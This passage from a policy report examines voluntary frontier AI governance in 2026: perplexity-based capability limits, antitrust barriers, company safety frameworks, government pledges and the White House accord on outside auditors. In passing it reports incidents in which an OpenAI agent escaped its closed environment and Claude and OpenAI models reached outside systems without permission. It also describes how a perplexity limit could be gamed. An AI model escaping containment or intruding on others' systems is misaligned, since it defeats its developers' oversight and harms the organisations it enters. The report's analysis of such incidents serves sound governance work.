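In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) took a more hopeful view of such clubs. They drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories. They concluded that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in both fields, and that AI consortia could similarly use developers' expertise and resources without overburdening them. They addressed five recommendations to consortia, including the Forum and a group convened by the US government's AI Safety Institute, and two to national regulators.

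Aviation shows that a voluntary scheme can be useful without rating anybody. Since 1976 pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to a confidential system run by NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for it and generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. NASA has no power to punish airlines or their staff, so people have less reason to hide errors. In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government also formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies accident data and agrees on remedies. The government credits the team with helping to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008.

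The Forum's information-sharing agreement could develop into something like aviation's voluntary reporting schemes more easily than into an INPO, because it doesn't require companies to admit rivals' engineers. But the aviation schemes developed under a regulator that certifies every airliner and licenses every pilot. Airlines that ignored the reports' findings still had to satisfy that regulator, and utilities that ignored INPO also had to satisfy a regulator. Both precedents therefore better support adding an industry body to a strong regulator than relying on an industry body until a regulator exists.

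### A shared limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that competing developers limit how capable their models may become. Rivals would find such a limit much harder to accept than shared advice, so the exchange that followed is a test of whether they can agree on a rule that requires them to give something up.

A contributor to Lawfare, a legal website, cites a paper by Amanda Askell and others that describes competition over AI safety as a collective action problem. All developers might be better off if they all took more care, but each expects to lose by doing so alone. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September, after one of its AI agents broke out of the closed environment in which it was running, and that this came "at a real competitive cost".

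In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested on 22 November 2026 that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The model's loss *L* is the average over a long text, and its perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better prediction. Developers normally measure loss after pretraining, when the model learns from a vast body of text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practises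 tasks and receives rewards for success.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity (loss) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and he expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable at that point. He therefore wants developers to commit to limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specified milestone.

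Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

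### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, something developers rarely disclose, and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

It does not capture progress from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

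| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The measure is also easy to game. To stay within a limit, a company needs its loss to make the model look worse than it is. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises Kaplan's argument that a change in training methods could do this at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that can never output the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite,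 yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

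Anthropic has a commercial reason to resist a simple version of the limit that uses average loss per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.90, and the one that splits it into 1,200 has an average of 0.75. The second would seem much closer to a limit of 0.70. Measuring total loss on a shared text would remove most of this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare such a text.

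However, Kaplan's main objections do not depend on that problem. Larsen and colleagues, who work outside both companies, also thought the measure was incomplete and could be gamed. Pachocki's own list of the proposal's weaknesses included the difficulty of comparing companies and the failure to count progress outside pretraining.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit. They think that egregious cheating would probably come to light and that the rule could be improved over time. They worry more about "overhang". If companies keep inventing better training methods that the limit stops them from using, capability could jump when someone lifts or breaks the limit. They would therefore restrict progress in those methods too, and they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance.

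Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. He also proposes placing outside auditors in the companies, because outsiders cannot test models that a company uses only internally. That would bring the AI industry closer to INPO than anything the Forum has done, though someone would still have to act on the auditors' findings.

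By early December the rivals had each published sensitive data and accepted in principle that some limit might be needed, which is more than the Forum had achieved in public. They had not agreed on what the limit should be, how to measure it or who would judge compliance. Fisheries scientists similarly argued over the definition of an overfished stock, but MSC already had a standard in force and certifiers to apply it during the argument.

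### The antitrust problem

Even if the companies settled on a limit, American antitrust law might forbid them to adopt it together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". According to an article in Lawfare, courts hold that blatant restraints such as price fixing are automatically illegal and judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The article treats an agreement among AI developers to pause development as a hard case. Such an agreement restricts what competitors offer their customers, as a cartel does, but its purpose is safety.

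A safety purpose does not by itself protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to weigh an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding prevented dangerous buildings, because the rule of reason covers only an agreement's effect on competition. Companies can also face antitrust suits over how they set standards. In the 1980s makers of steel conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they were not immune from an antitrust suit. Rivals could bring similar claims against AI companies that wrote a safety limit to suit themselves.

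Companies also have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained to the antitrust agencies that the previous administration had withdrawn their guidelines from 2000 without replacing them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The uncertainty may already limit cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems but used only publicly released models. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may hold back joint work on unreleased models, which a capability limit would have to cover.

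The dispute became urgent on 12 September 2026, when the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Within ten days, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of their paying subscribers. The suit is only an allegation, but it shows the risk companies take when they announce similar plans at the same time.

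AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration sees the request as an attempt to protect their lead (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, questioned their sincerity in asking for regulation and an exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. These suspicions have some basis, since a limit that stopped every developer at the same point would leave today's leaders in front. But King and Lenox's study suggests that an agreement without sanctions may achieve little, and sanctions are the part of such an agreement that most resembles a cartel.

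Not everyone thinks that the companies need an exemption. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked contributors whether existing law could already tell genuine, narrowly drawn safety cooperation from collusion. Companies could also reduce the antitrust risk by acting alone. Kaplan reads Pachocki's proposal as limits that developers could adopt individually. A company that sets its own limit without an agreement generally does not breach Section 1. But it has no assurance that its rivals will stop at the same point, and OpenAI wanted a shared rule to provide that assurance.

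## AI companies' own safety frameworks and pledges

An AI developer that cannot agree on a limit with its rivals can still set its own, and leading developers have done so since 2023 in documents called safety frameworks. A framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets out how the company will look for them and which safeguards it will add when a model has them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. In 2025, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with a published framework.

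### One model's path through one framework

Anthropic wrote the first framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds, and for each one it separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what Anthropic thinks every developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
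|---|---|---|
| AI that helps people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep at least its present safeguards, including classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and access controls | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI that replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, which probably requires security against leading state hackers |
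| Widely trusted AI that could commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI that automates research, especially AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and test models' behaviour | Meet a higher standard on all of the above, with safeguards that hold even against the company's own chief executive |

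Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for the first and third thresholds, but it does not guarantee that it will, and it says it cannot commit to them unilaterally.

The fourth threshold has the most exact definition. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, so doubling the speed would mean about 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

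When Anthropic trains a new model, its staff study what the model can do and how it behaves. The company's safety policy has no fixed list of tests, because Anthropic found that such lists went out of date, so staff have to argue their case from the best evidence they have. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis if it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. If it uses the model only internally, it must publish one within 30 days of concluding that the model could pose much greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than earlier models. A longer Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers all released models and the riskiest internal ones.

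Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, read each Risk Report along with colleagues' criticisms of it. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. Their decision then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust need to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that rivals' models already create.

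Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The Trust can also request a review. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect.

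In the autumn of 2026, it was unclear whether Anthropic's models had crossed the automated-research threshold. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed its models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5, and rated the risk from automated research as low. METR, which read a private version of the report, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. In documentation dated 9 November for its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold but called this judgment uncertain.

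The next day Anthropic stated in a prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The rule on compulsory review refers to a model that has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic can meet the threshold without triggering the review, and the company itself decides which reading applies.

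On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's policy no longer contained a general promise to pause.

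### From one policy to twelve

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, set out a series of "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

OpenAI followed in December 2023. Under the plan summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could deploy a model or continue developing it only if its risk rating was low enough. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated above "medium" after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, with thresholds it calls critical capability levels. Most of the other frameworks appeared shortly before a February 2025 deadline that companies had accepted at a summit in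 Seoul.

Meta's framework, published that month, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta pledged to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. It also said it would not release a model that gave attackers significant help until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, published a draft of its safety framework in February 2025 and a full version in August. Under the framework, a model should lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Such documents rarely include a number that outsiders can test. However, the threshold is lenient, and a company can train a model to do well on a test it has named in advance.

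### What the revisions changed

Companies have both added and dropped thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic added one for AI that speeds up AI research. It also downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help to a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic said that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.

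OpenAI narrowed its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 by removing persuasion, which it had tracked since 2023. It said it would deal with persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use (Fortune, 2025). The 2025 framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, according to AINews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework With New AI Risk Domains*.

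In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The new framework's risk tiers include harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

Some revisions made the rules stricter. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this change but finds the new governance section thin, and notes that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Trust the power to request outside reviews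 and approve the reviewer.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its third-level security standard. Opus 4 was the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The reasoning may be sound, but a forest certifier would not let a landowner narrow the standard the week before an audit.

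Anthropic also clarified its definition of automated research in July 2026. It had been unclear whether the threshold would count as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, kept overall progress steady. Anthropic decided that it would not, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. Four months later it announced that it had met even the clarified threshold, so the change did not delay that finding for long.

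### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic removed its general promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others went ahead, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Three commitments that depend on competitors took its place. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that point can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay development until it does. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar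 or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances, as it clarified in April 2026.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. Fortune reported that this could extend to a model with "critical" risk, OpenAI's top category. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. The website AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new text was better organised but objected that it seldom specified how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. In the site's view, this left little that the company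 had to live up to.

Google DeepMind noted in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework could have much the same effect, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model already enables it.

Clauses of this kind address a real problem, but they let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard. The company that benefits from an exception also decides whether the conditions for it have been met. One of Anthropic's commitments to delay requires proof that rivals are far behind, and the other requires proof that all relevant rivals are careful. Neither is likely to apply while several companies have similar models and the public knows little about their safeguards. Independent auditors who could vouch for each developer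 would make the second commitment much easier to trigger.

Amodei's pause in November 2026 seems to have gone further than the policy required. But a voluntary pause gives rivals no assurance about how long it will last, and the company can end it without breaking a promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic's voluntary steps demonstrate principles that should become law, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also writes that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

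### Pledges made to governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, protect model weights, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, and develop ways to label AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024, but xAI never did. The commitments had no deadline and no procedure for checking compliance.

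The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more demanding. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The signatories included Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and xAI. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen, and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign. Four more companies joined later.

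The pledge increased the number of frameworks, but only ten of the sixteen original signatories were among the twelve developers on METR's 2025 list. The other six (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had not published a framework that METR counted.

The newest pledge is the Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November 2026. The French presidency's text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to work with governments on sharing warnings about serious incidents.

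Published lists of signatories to the Paris declaration differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, among them the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six governments and ten companies, adding Sakana AI of Japan. The Canadian government gave the same figures as Stanciuc and said the list remained open, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), so some governments may have signed later. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion. Amazon and SpaceXAI are on neither list.

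The Paris Call covers models in training and in internal use, which the White House commitments of 2023 largely left out. But it sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as weak. It is also weaker than the Seoul commitments on when a company must stop, since it names no such point. Signatories do commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities "established or recognized". Under that wording, a government could recognise a private standard, as the British government recognised FSC certificates for its timber purchases.

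### Did the companies keep their word?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and searched for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting their trained models from theft. The average score on that commitment was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

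The method measures disclosure, so a company that secured its models well but said nothing about it would score zero. The scores are therefore limited evidence of how companies behaved. The pledge was also flawed, because it gave outsiders no way to tell a company that quietly kept a promise from one that ignored it.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would reach 52 per cent. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate or named a level of ability at which it would stop development, although the Seoul pledge had asked for something close to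 both.

The study assesses only written documents, and a company could behave better or worse than its document. The criteria also favour detail, which Anthropic has been removing on the grounds that exact lists of safeguards become outdated. Both studies predate the 2026 revisions.

In December 2024, a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded six companies on safety. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and Meta got an F. A year later, the project's highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI.

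Companies have also reviewed their own compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four cases in which it had not fully followed the first version of its policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter one had led to rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but Anthropic was relaxing a deadline it had set for itself and missed.

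### The framework as a certification scheme

Under a safety framework, one company does the jobs that FSC, its certifiers and ASI divide between them. The company writes the standard, gathers the evidence, decides whether it has passed and can change the standard afterwards. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, including five times between February and July 2026, and none of the changes needed approval from an assembly like FSC's.

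Anthropic has borrowed some parts of a certification scheme. It promises to choose outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company and enough independence to be candid. It also commissions a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. Like the later audits under Responsible Care, that check doesn't cover results. Anthropic grades itself on other goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached one in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal, which Anthropic both set and tested itself, was an internal method of finding ways round its biological-weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders to whom it paid rewards.

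Because a framework is public, however, people with no formal role can hold the company to it. They can compare versions, which is how critics noticed that OpenAI had removed persuasion and that Anthropic had excluded insiders. They can also dispute the company's reasoning. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding on automated R&D, and in November METR questioned whether the July models were still below the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It gave its own reasons, so METR's review may not have prompted the change.

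Risk Reports can also reveal failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, highlights Anthropic's disclosure that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which led the company to revise an earlier risk rating for the worse. The public could not have learned of a similar lapse from Responsible Care's early self-assessments, which went only to the trade association. Publishing the frameworks has also given legislators in California, New York and the European Union a basis for binding rules.

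Amodei also describes an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says that after a few have done so, the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures, and he has a stake in being believed. But because researchers are scarce, they could pressure AI companies much as B&Q pressured its timber suppliers, if they can see which companies keep their promises.

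## The White House accord of 2026 and outside auditors

A company that writes its own safety framework usually judges for itself whether it has followed it. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six American technology companies met President Donald Trump at the White House and promised to bring in outside auditors to check their safety controls. They signed the short White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Until then, governments and a few non-profits such as METR had done most of the outside checking of unreleased models.

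### Government testing before release

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before release. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), often works with Britain's AI Security Institute. In 2025 CAISI's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attack exploiting the flaws could take over the user's session and worked about half the time. OpenAI reported it fixed both within one business day.

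In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models before release, but participation remained voluntary for companies. In a debate recorded in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that developing frontier models is interstate commerce and merits a federal law that overrides state rules.

On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports that the government kept its rulebook private and that smaller developers were unhappy. By contrast, FSC and MSC publish their standards, so campaigners and producers can dispute them.

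Testing a finished model also leaves much of a developer's conduct unexamined. In the months before the accord, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. The cause in Anthropic's cases was how the company ran its experiments, which a government test of the finished model would probably not have revealed.

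### The four commitments

At a state dinner for China's president the week before the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about a joint pledge, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He reportedly also wrote the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The accord therefore began much as the Sustainable Forestry Initiative did, with a member of the industry it covers.

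Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four layers of control:

1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the company must also keep its models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
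3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all these people and sees that the company acts on them.

*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes most of this text. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

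American listed companies have a similar arrangement for their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers to assess their own financial controls, outside auditors to test those controls at larger companies, and independent directors to oversee the auditors. But the Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can bar them from auditing listed companies. The accord has no equivalent of that board or of the shared accounting rules against which auditors judge a company's books.

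The outside auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with lax controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed. Responsible Care's auditors have the same limitation. The auditor also reports to the directors, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to publish the findings.

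### Who signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. White House documents from December list SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI unit. Musk plans to rename the unit again, to SpaceXSI (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

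The accord includes xAI, which stayed out of the White House commitments of 2023, and Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Call. Microsoft and Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Both develop their own models and sell other companies' models through their cloud services. No Chinese developer has signed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg and Amodei each described the accord as a start, although Amodei has argued for slower development and Zuckerberg's company has not been known for caution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as Washington's decision to respond to a run of safety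 failures with self-regulation.

Basu also notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, the accord's most useful provision may be the one that lets internal teams and auditors raise concerns with independent directors.

### Deadlines without penalties

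The accord set no dates. At the signing, Trump spoke of creating a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has since dealt with the companies. Clayton knows the financial model well, having led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, from 2017 to 2020.

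On 3 December 2026 the White House published the deadlines the task force had agreed with the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

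Each company will write the standards its auditor needs, but it is due to hire the auditor at least a month before the deadline for those standards. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that audits have no completion deadline. A company could sign a contract in December, receive the first report a year later, and still meet every deadline.

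The pledges are voluntary, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty under the accord. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chair Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force, might still penalize a company, since it can act against those that deceive the public. A developer could be at risk if it announced an audit and never commissioned one, but probably not if it commissioned a weak audit and described it accurately.

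### What a full audit would check

The most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), appeared eight months before the accord. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party checking, with deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish. The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, UL Solutions (a testing company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories) and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI products. Contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

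A developer might claim that its classifiers screen every request that could help someone make a biological weapon. A capability test, such as the experiment with novices that the Frontier Model Forum describes, measures how much the model helps a would-be attacker. A tester can also try to trick the model into answering. Neither test would show whether the screening runs on all of the company's products all the time.

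An auditor would look at the engineering records to see which products send traffic through the classifiers, and compare a sample of logs with the claim. The auditor could then interview the engineers who maintain the system, find out who can switch it off, and check whether the people who approved the model's release had seen accurate test results. An outsider testing the model in an ordinary chat window could easily miss a fault like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

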